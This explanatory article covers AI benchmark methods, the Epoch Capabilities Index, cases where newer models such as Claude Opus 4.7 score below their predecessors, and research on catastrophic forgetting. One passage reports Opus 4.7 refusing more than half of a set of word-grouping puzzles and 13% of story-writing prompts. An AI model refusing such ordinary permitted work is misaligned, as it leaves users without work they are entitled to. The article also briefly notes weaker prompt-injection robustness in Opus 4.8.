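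The correlations come from models that took both tests, so they don't test the accumulation assumption for the models where developers rely on it most, those that took only the harder one. Developers seldom report new models' scores on old tests, so Krakauer had few recent scores on benchmarks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and Epoch AI left out benchmarks created before 2023.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

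The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, turns the general factor into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which uses a formula very like the Rasch model:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term, α, is the benchmark's slope. When the slope is steep, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. The formula also differs from the Rasch model in that it predicts a model's average score on a whole benchmark rather than its result on one item.

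Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They start with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjust them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Models that took several tests make it possible to place all the tests on one scale. If a model took both an old test and a new one, its two scores help show how much harder the new test is, so models that never took the same test can still be compared.

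The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-4 scores about 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 about 93%, even if no one has run the test. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

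The ECI's formula gives the more capable model the higher predicted score on every benchmark. If a model is better overall but worse on one benchmark, the lower score can appear only as a prediction error. The formula therefore relies on the assumption that abilities accumulate, and the evidence for this assumption is how small the errors are.

The gaps between predicted and actual scores are fairly small. The predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy, because Ho and colleagues checked the predictions against the same scores they had used to fit it. A better test used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They used some models to relate capability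 to time horizon and checked the result on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for a single benchmark.

The remaining errors differ by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things, and they acknowledge that which of two models ranks higher can depend on the field.

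A small lead on the index also doesn't always establish that one model is more capable than another, even when it sets a new record. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The next model to set a record, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 144.6, with an overlapping interval from 142.6 to 147.3.

### A second dimension, and the effect of reasoning models

After removing the general factor from the scores, Epoch AI found a second component that gives positive weight to benchmarks in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw the weights identified the pattern as Claude, and the five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant compared with random data, but it fits the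 errors that Ho and colleagues describe and Anthropic's known emphasis on coding.

Krakauer reports a larger change. On four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval), the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 arrived, it explained 64%. If the general factor has weakened this much, an overall score is a poorer guide to a particular skill than it used to be.

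The 64% comes from only four models. Krakauer says this is too few for the usual significance test and treats the result as descriptive. When he pooled models of all dates, the share stayed above 90%, but older models dominate that calculation and could hide a recent change.

Krakauer's comparison of two earlier periods is more informative. On the five-benchmark set, the share fell from 92% for models released up to March 2024 to 77% for those released from April to September 2024. He attributes this to developers starting to specialise. Saturation could produce a similar fall, because benchmarks on which every model scores well correlate poorly even if a single ability underlies them. Each group had only seven models, too few to tell which explanation is right, and no second factor was statistically significant in any of his tests.

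Krakauer also argues that models trade abilities off against each other. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Gains in advanced reasoning that came at the cost of simpler skills would be direct evidence against accumulation, but the calculation itself produces most of this effect. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. A model that is above average on some benchmarks must then be below average on others. With five benchmarks of similar spread, the average correlation has to be about −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

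Those correlations still group MATH with GPQA Diamond and GSM8K with HumanEval, which may indicate that some models are relatively stronger at difficult reasoning and others at routine execution. Even a model that is relatively weaker at routine work can be better at it than its predecessor.

### Why one factor explains so much

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one. Scores then rise together only because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all of them.

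If whatever improved a model's score on a harder test also supports the easier one, dropping the easier test is fairly safe. Otherwise, the older ability lasts only as long as developers keep training for it or at least avoid damaging it. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if one ability governed everything, though Epoch AI notes that such training may carry over well to other tasks. It suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not seen in training and checking whether their scores follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

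Model size offers a third explanation. Kearns analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that the dominant factor appeared mostly to reflect the number of weights. Larger models do better on almost every test, so a collection of models of very different sizes will show a strong factor of this kind. A statistical model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores, fitted the data better without the dominant factor.

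If size explains much of the general factor, the factor is little help in predicting how further training changes a model. A version fine-tuned on legal documents normally has as many weights as the original, so any differences between them come from the training. A correlation that arises because large models beat small ones can't predict those differences.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5

Two leading models from 2026 show how an overall ranking can mislead. GPT-6 Astra ranks above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the ECI. If that lead held on every test, as the index's formula predicts, Astra would also be ahead on Humanity's Last Exam. In the table that OpenAI published when it launched Astra in September 2026, it is behind:

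| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 57.9% | 44.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.8% |

The last row is more credible because OpenAI had no reason to make its own model look worse. Humanity's Last Exam has roughly 2,500 questions, so a gap of 6.6 points is also too large to be due to chance. The gap could still partly reflect differences in the tools each model had, since OpenAI's table doesn't show that they were the same. The FrontierMath lead is less certain because Tier 4 has only about 40 problems and the gap is about four problems.

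The same table shows a reversal between two programming tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 scored 44.5% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1%. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly ahead, at 73.8% to 69.9%. DeepSWE was the easier test for both models, yet Fable 5's large lead on the harder test did not carry over to it. The four-point difference on DeepSWE might be noise, but if a single scale of ability explained both results, Fable 5 would be expected to lead clearly on DeepSWE too.

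Even composite scores differ on which model is best, because each combines different tests. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5 scores 62.1 and Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their order is reversed on the ECI. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, had a larger lead over Astra on the Intelligence Index, at 65.7. But on 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied on a later version of its index.

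### What the general factor allows you to expect

Given the general factor, it is reasonable to expect, before the easier tests are run, that a new general-purpose model well ahead of an old one on a range of hard benchmarks will probably score at least as well on average across the easier ones. This expectation is strongest when the gap in overall capability is large and the untested benchmark resembles those already in the index.

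A model's overall score is a less reliable guide to its performance on any one benchmark. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks behind it, but the lowest was 0.46, even though every benchmark contributes to the index. Epoch AI's separate indexes for particular fields also show how much a model's ability in one field can differ from its overall score. In its example, a model with a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model at 160, so it must do worse than 155 would suggest on some other benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can have a low overall score while being very capable in its own field.

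The general factor does not guarantee that a new model keeps any particular skill. Suppose that ten of the 500 items in the earlier example test unit conversion, and that the new model has lost this skill completely. If it still passes 98.2% of the other 490 items, its total is about 481, or 96.2%. This is higher than the old model's 95.3%, as the general factor would lead us to expect, even though the old model got nearly all of the unit conversions right and the new one fails them all. A company that depends on unit conversion would need to test those ten items separately.

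## Newer models that scored lower than their predecessors

The lost unit conversions were an invented example, but Claude Opus 4.7 is a real model that improved in most areas while falling far behind its predecessor in one. Anthropic released it in April 2026 and called it a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. The website allthings.how compares the two using figures from the system card for Opus 4.7, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model:

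| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| DeepSearchQA (research on the web) | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| MRCR v2, 8 needles, 256k tokens | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| MRCR v2, 8 needles, 1M tokens | 78.3% | 32.2% |

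The one-point fall on ARC-AGI-1 could easily be chance. The falls of 33 and 46 points on MRCR v2 could not.

### What MRCR asks of a model

In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the model receives a very long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about a particular topic, and gets a different poem each time. The model must then reproduce one of them, say the fourth, so it has to identify the poem by its order as well as its topic. The hardest version has eight "needles", or competing passages.

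Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the tests and their scoring. The "256k" tests use prompts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), and the "1M" tests use prompts of 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens. The score is the average similarity between the model's replies and the correct passages, so Opus 4.7's 59.2% is not the percentage of items it got right.

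Opus 4.6's high scores were new. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller Anthropic model, scored 10.8% at 256k and 18.5% at 1M. Opus 4.7 scored well above Sonnet 4.5, but someone who chose Opus 4.6 for this ability and then upgraded to Opus 4.7 would have lost much of the benefit.

### Whether Opus 4.7 reasons too little

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a review of the model's capabilities and early users' reactions, suggests that Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6 on MRCR because of the thinking budget. As Mowshowitz understands it, Opus 4.6 achieved its scores with a very large budget, in a way that Opus 4.7 doesn't support. Users of Opus 4.6 could reserve a fixed number of tokens for reasoning, but Opus 4.7 has only "adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how much to reason and users can adjust this only indirectly, through an effort setting.

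If the missing setting were the whole explanation, Opus 4.6 should also do badly with adaptive thinking. Anthropic had tested it both ways:

| Opus 4.6 on MRCR v2 | 64,000-token thinking budget | Adaptive thinking, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| 256k | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| 1M | 78.3% | 76.0% |

Opus 4.6 did about equally well in both modes, so the loss of the fixed budget can't by itself account for the drop.

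A weaker version of the explanation is still possible. Adaptive thinking may work differently in the two models, so that Opus 4.7 stops reasoning on these tasks sooner than Opus 4.6 did. Mowshowitz thinks most of Opus 4.7's problems come from flaws in its adaptive thinking. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who tested whether models could identify her as the author of an unpublished text. Opus 4.7 identified her in all five attempts with maximum thinking, but was unreliable in the ordinary chat product, where it sometimes needed a prompt to think more.

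On the other hand, Anthropic's launch announcement says that Opus 4.7 thinks more than its predecessor at higher effort levels, mainly in the later turns of long agentic tasks. MRCR requires only one reply, so this doesn't rule out too little reasoning as the cause of the lower score. If that is the cause, Opus 4.7's MRCR score should rise steeply as it reasons for longer. Publishing the score and the number of reasoning tokens at each effort level would test this.

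Opus 4.7's new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, could also have made the test harder. Anthropic says it can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text, so a prompt of 256,000 tokens could become one of about 346,000. This is probably a minor factor at most, because Opus 4.6 still scored 78.3% on prompts of more than 524,000 tokens.

### Whether the model lost an ability

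Opus 4.7's scores on other long-context tests mostly rose, which suggests that it had not become worse at using long inputs in general. One of these tests, GraphWalks, fills the prompt with a list of connections between points, each named by a random string of characters. In one task, the model must find every point exactly a given number of steps from a starting point (a breadth-first search). In the other, it must find a point's "parents", which are all the points with a connection leading to it. The score, F1, penalises both omitted points and wrong ones.

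Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which followed in May, gives results for all three models:

| GraphWalks (F1) | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 256k | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| Breadth-first search, 1M | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| Parents, 256k | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Parents, 1M | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on three of the four tasks and scored 1.8 points lower on the fourth. These results are strong evidence against a general loss of long-context ability.

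Opus 4.7 may have gotten worse at a narrower skill. MRCR requires a model to tell apart passages that answer identical requests and to keep track of their order. In GraphWalks, every point has a unique name, so the model can find the right one by matching its characters exactly. A model could therefore improve at following connections while getting worse at distinguishing and ordering similar passages. If so, Opus 4.7 should also do badly on other tests with many near-duplicates, and extra reasoning should help only a little. The published scores don't show whether the cause is this or too little reasoning, and it could be both.

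Even a real loss might not be forgetting, because Opus 4.7 may not have started from Opus 4.6's weights. Latent Space's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), a summary of the discussion around the launch, reports that some outside researchers took the new tokenizer as a sign that Anthropic had trained a new base model, while others suspected that it had distilled Opus 4.7 from its more powerful Claude Mythos Preview.

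### Whether the test matters

Boris Cherny, an Anthropic employee, wrote on X that the company had kept MRCR in the system card "for scientific honesty" but was phasing it out. He said the test piles up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long inputs. He also said that Anthropic cares more about applied work with long inputs than about retrieving individual passages, and that GraphWalks is a better signal of such work.

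These arguments are about how much the drop matters, not its cause. If they are right, people who work with long inputs should notice little or no decline. User reports are too few and too mixed to test this. Mowshowitz quotes one user who found that Opus 4.7 still coded well with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens in its context. Latent Space describes several others who thought long-context performance had worsened, but they mostly cited scores on MRCR and similar tests, so their reports add little independent evidence. Cherny said that Opus 4.7 did very well on long-context code in internal use, but gave no figures.

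Cherny's criticism of MRCR is reasonable, but it came at a convenient time. In February, Anthropic had presented MRCR as a better test of long-context comprehension than simpler retrieval tests, and reported that Opus 4.6 scored highest on it. But Cherny points out that the system card for Mythos Preview, which came out before Opus 4.7, had already omitted MRCR.

The drop also matters more to some users than to others. A programmer may never need to choose between eight near-identical passages, but a lawyer might ask for the liability clause from the fourth of eight contract drafts in one file. That task is very close to MRCR, so the lawyer has good reason to test Opus 4.7 on such files before switching to it.

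The Opus 4.8 card reports long-context results only for GraphWalks, so it doesn't show whether the model recovered what Opus 4.7 lost on MRCR. Opus 4.8's large gains on GraphWalks are weak evidence that it did, since Opus 4.7 also improved on GraphWalks while its MRCR score fell sharply.

### Drops that depend on the test conditions

Opus 4.7 originally scored lower than Opus 4.6 on DeepSearchQA, 89.1% compared with 91.3%, but the drop disappeared when Anthropic ran the models again for the Opus 4.8 card. In the new runs, Anthropic gave every model the same budget of one million tokens and switched off compaction. Opus 4.6 scored 88.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 89.4%, each with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so they are about level under those conditions. Opus 4.6 might still be better with compaction and a much larger budget, which it had when it scored 91.3%.

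Anthropic also changed the BrowseComp harness for the Opus 4.8 card and reran the older models. It blocked more websites that might contain the answers and used adaptive thinking for every result, although Opus 4.6 had originally done better on this test with thinking disabled. Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% in the new harness, higher than both of its predecessors. That score isn't comparable with the 83.7% that Opus 4.6 got in the old harness.

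A model's settings sometimes affect its score more than the change of model does. On MCP-Atlas, which tests how well a model uses software tools over several steps, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort and 62.7% at the next level down, while Opus 4.5 scored 62.3%. Whether Opus 4.6 did better or worse than its predecessor therefore depends on a setting that users can change. Anthropic made the lower figure its official result to avoid choosing the most flattering one. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 later scored much higher, at 79.1% and 82.2%, though changes in the test may explain part of such a large jump.

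OpenAI's GPT-5.4 seemed worse with long inputs than GPT-5.2 because its average included harder items that GPT-5.2 had not been tested on. According to the blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), the two models scored about the same on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, the longest GPT-5.2 was tested on. GPT-5.4's low scores came from longer inputs, of up to a million tokens.

A model's score can also depend on who runs the test. GPT-5.2 scored 70.0% on MRCR at 256k in OpenAI's own test and 63.9% in a test by an outside group, Context Arena. A six-point gap between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better if different organisations tested them.

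Refusals can also lower a score. Mowshowitz reports results from Lech Mazur, who runs several independent benchmarks. On an extended set of Connections puzzles, in which the player sorts words into groups, Opus 4.7 refused more than half of the questions. It scored 90.9% on those it answered, against 94.7% for Opus 4.6, so refusals explain most of the drop but perhaps not all of it. On Mazur's story-writing test, it refused 13% of the prompts but did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the rest. On a third test, which measures whether a model can identify a common theme from examples, the score fell from 80.6 to 72.8 even though refusals played no part. Opus 4.7's low scores therefore probably don't all have the same explanation.

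### When the developer wants a lower score

Developers sometimes try to make a model worse at something. Anthropic says that while training Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to lower those but not others. The concern is that a model that can find and exploit software weaknesses helps criminals as well as defenders. Anthropic had just restricted access to Mythos Preview for this reason, and wanted to test new protections on a less capable model.

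Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's ability to attack software through training, but its announcement doesn't say how well this worked. According to Latent Space, users noticed that Opus 4.7 still beat Opus 4.6 on some tests of exploiting software, including one that involved the Firefox browser. Opus 4.7 is better at programming overall, which would normally make it better at attacking software too. The training may have cancelled only part of that increase, and a comparison with Opus 4.6 wouldn't reveal this. Measuring the effect would require a version of Opus 4.7 made without that training, which only Anthropic could produce.

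Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests. These work differently from the training, because blocking a request doesn't remove the ability from the weights. According to the Opus 4.8 card, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests without safeguards, but with safeguards the two performed comparably. An ordinary customer might therefore conclude that the new model had not improved in this area. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use Opus 4.7 for legitimate cybersecurity work, so customers may differ in what they can do with the same model.

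Safeguards can hide a decline from one model to the next. Anthropic found that, in several settings, Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Safeguards closed the gap in practice, but someone who ran Opus 4.8 without them would be more exposed in those settings than with Opus 4.7.

A published score for a dangerous capability may come from a checkpoint that was never released to the public. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several checkpoints and found that some were better on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while others were better at cyber or autonomous tasks. To be cautious about risk, its assessment used the highest score from any checkpoint. If the next model's score comes from its released version, it could look like a decline even if the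 released models were equally capable.

### Two older cases

The best-known dispute over whether a model had become worse concerned GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether particular numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had damaged the model.

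Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Neither version seemed able to tell whether a number was prime. In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors without checking whether the code itself was correct.

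Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added non-prime numbers to their test, so that half the numbers were prime. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation but the March result does not. The June version was also less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step, which Chen and colleagues thought explained part of the fall. So the March version could do something useful with that prompt that the June version did not, but this doesn't show that the June version was unable to do it.

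Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can cause trouble for users. Software that automatically ran code written by GPT-4 would have broken in June, however capable the model still was. Anthropic similarly warned that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, so old prompts can produce unexpected results, and advised users to revise them. One user quoted by Mowshowitz disliked the model at first but found it much better than Opus 4.6 after changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

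The other case is about chess. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. It could supply the next move when given the written record of a game, and the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its strength at about 1750 Elo, the level of a decent club player. A year later, the blogger Dynomight had it and several other models, including the newer GPT-4o, play against a chess program at its easiest setting. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won every game, and nearly all the others lost almost every game.

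In Dynomight's follow-up, GPT-4o played chess far better when it was given a few examples and told to repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. Much of its weakness therefore came from how the test prompted it for a move, which complicated the earlier impression that training models for conversation had destroyed their ability to play chess. GPT-4o and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the older model it was compared with, may also have seen different numbers of chess games in training. The comparison could not show forgetting, because GPT-4o was not known to be derived from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

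OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general-purpose models on the website Kaggle in August 2025. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did not take part, so the result doesn't show whether o3 played at least as well as the older model.

### How to sort a reported drop

A newer model can score lower for several reasons at once. The checks below start with the cheapest:

- Changed settings: Compare the prompts, effort levels, token limits, harnesses and test items, then run both models under the same conditions. If the gap closes, as it did on DeepSearchQA, the new model may be just as capable, though it may need different settings to show it.
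- Chance: Run each model several times. A gap no bigger than the usual difference between runs of one model needs no further explanation.
- A change in the service around the model: Look for a new default effort level, added instructions, new filters or slower responses. After Opus 4.7's launch, a bug inserted a malware warning into conversations where it didn't belong, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic notes that slower responses can lower a score on Terminal-Bench, because its tasks have fixed time limits. If the same checkpoint does well through one route and badly through another, the weights are not the cause.
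- Intended removal: Read the developer's announcement and system card for capabilities that it tried to reduce, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. A deliberate reduction may show up only as a smaller gain than expected.
- A trade-off in training: Suspect this when the gap persists under matched conditions, with plenty of reasoning and prompts suited to the new model, especially if other scores rose.

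## Why new training can damage an old ability

Training a model on new material can damage abilities that seem unrelated to it. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on medical questions. It became more accurate on medicine but far worse at mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce error on the new examples and does nothing to protect other abilities. Since many tasks depend on the same weights, a change that helps with medicine can harm mathematical reasoning.

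### Two weights and two tasks

A network with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 solve it. If both weights start at 0, training changes them equally, and both end at 0.5.

Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. The current weights give an output of 0.5. The training algorithm changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₁ falls to 0 while w₂, whose input is 0, stays at 0.5. The network now solves B, but its output on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

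| Training | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B alternately | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weights 0 and 1 solve both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't find them because B's error doesn't depend on w₂. The network therefore loses the old ability because of the order of training, not because it lacks the capacity for both.

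Training on a new task does no harm to A if the new input is at right angles to A's, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to 0. For example, (1, −1) is at right angles to A's input, (1, 1). If the target for (1, −1) is 1, training moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0, and the output on A is still 1. When the products don't add up to 0, training on the new task also changes the output on A. The change can be towards A's target or away from it, so further training can produce gains as well as forgetting.

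### The first demonstrations

McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that involve a 1 until it answered them all correctly, and then trained it on the 17 that involve a 2. After one round of training on the second set, it could no longer answer the first set properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first.

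In another experiment, their network easily learned two lists of paired items when it trained on both together, but learning the second list after the first made the network forget the first. They tried adding units, changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) and freezing some weights, but none of this helped enough. Ratcliff found the same problem in 1990 in both small and large networks. French's 1999 review linked it to overlap between a network's internal patterns for old and new inputs. This overlap is the equivalent, in a network with many weights, of inputs that are not at right angles.

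### How much damage a change in the weights does

Near a solution to task A, the damage from a small change in the weights is approximately

damage ≈ ½ × (weight change) × (curvature of A's loss) × (weight change)

The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and its curvature describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the solution. The formula has no slope term because the slope is zero at a minimum. With many weights, the change in the weights is a list of numbers, and the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights.

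In the example, suppose A's loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Every entry in its curvature table is then 1, and the formula becomes ½(change in w₁ + change in w₂)². Training on B changed the weights by −0.5 and 0, so the damage is 0.125. Changes of −0.5 and +0.5 would have moved the weights further but done no damage, so the distance the weights move is a poor guide to forgetting.

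The formula also implies that a model should forget less if its pretraining ends in a region where the loss is flatter. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested this by pretraining language models of 20 million to 150 million weights with a method that steers training toward flat regions. In one comparison, these models forgot 80% less than models from standard pretraining after both were fine-tuned on programming data to the same loss. This is good evidence that curvature matters, though the models were thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial ones.

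### Elastic weight consolidation

If the developer knows the curvature, training on B can include a penalty for damage to A without using any of A's data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called their version of this elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. Ideally, training would minimise the losses on A and B together. EWC replaces A's loss with the approximation above and keeps only the curvature entries that pair each weight with itself, because a full table for a billion weights would have a billion billion entries. This gives

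loss = (loss on B) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the current value of a weight and θᵢ* its value after training on A. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, approximates its curvature and is cheap to compute. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to A.

The constant λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. It makes explicit the stability–plasticity trade-off, in which a model must be stable enough to keep old abilities but plastic enough to learn new ones.

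EWC can't fully solve the two-weight example. With λ = 1, the weights settle at 0.25 and 0.5, so the output is 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, halfway between learning B and keeping A. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that raising w₂ would make up for lowering w₁. Using the full curvature table would lead to weights of 0 and 1, which solve both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected EWC to work in larger networks because they have so many possible solutions that one for B is probably close to the one for A.

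They tested EWC on recognising handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a new fixed pattern. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally protected the first task better but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network retained the first task and learned the second. On sets of ten Atari games, a plainly trained network never learned to play more than one game, while a network trained with EWC learned several. The Atari network also had separate short-term memories and a few separate weights for each game, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the benefit on digit tasks, though EWC slightly impaired learning of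 the new ones.

### Replay, and when a model runs out of room

Replay, the other classic remedy, mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. In the two-weight example, it leads to the weights that solve both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accept that this prevents forgetting but consider it impractical for many tasks because the stored examples would keep accumulating.

Mixing a small amount of old data into new training can be enough to prevent most forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a method for continuing pretraining on new text that adds a small share of the original text and adjusts the learning rate. Forgetting was close to negligible in models of 405 million and 10 billion weights. But developers often keep their pretraining data private, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may have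 no original data to use.

A language model can generate examples to replace its old training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding but keeping only the last three digits. With ordinary training, the model forgot each task as it learned the next. When they had it generate examples of its earlier tasks and mixed these into the training, it forgot none of them.

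Marek and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. When they gave the model only the marker that opens a text, it produced passages resembling ordinary pretraining data. Penalizing the model for changing its predictions on these passages almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. However, ordinary training on another developer's pretraining text made the model forget more than fine-tuning without replay did. They suggest that the model had to learn this text as new material.

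Replay can't help if no set of weights solves all the tasks. Suppose the two-weight network also has to give 0 for the input (0, 1). This requires w₂ to be 0, and B requires w₁ to be 0, so the network can only output 0 on A. Language models can reach a similar limit. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, after which it could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve in Spanish without getting worse in English.

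Some developers train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them as capable as possible while keeping them cheap to run. Such models may have little spare capacity, so fine-tuning may damage their existing abilities more than it would those of a larger model of similar quality.

### What changes in large pretrained models

McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned only a few sums before the new training began. Post-training, by contrast, starts from a pretrained model, and pretraining gives some protection against forgetting. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that large pretrained networks resisted forgetting significantly better than networks trained from random starting weights.

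*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports two explanations, which fit the two-weight example and the damage formula. Pretrained weights tend to lie in flatter regions of the loss, and as pretrained models grow, their internal representations may become closer to perpendicular. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), Ramasesh and colleagues found no such benefit of size in networks trained from scratch.

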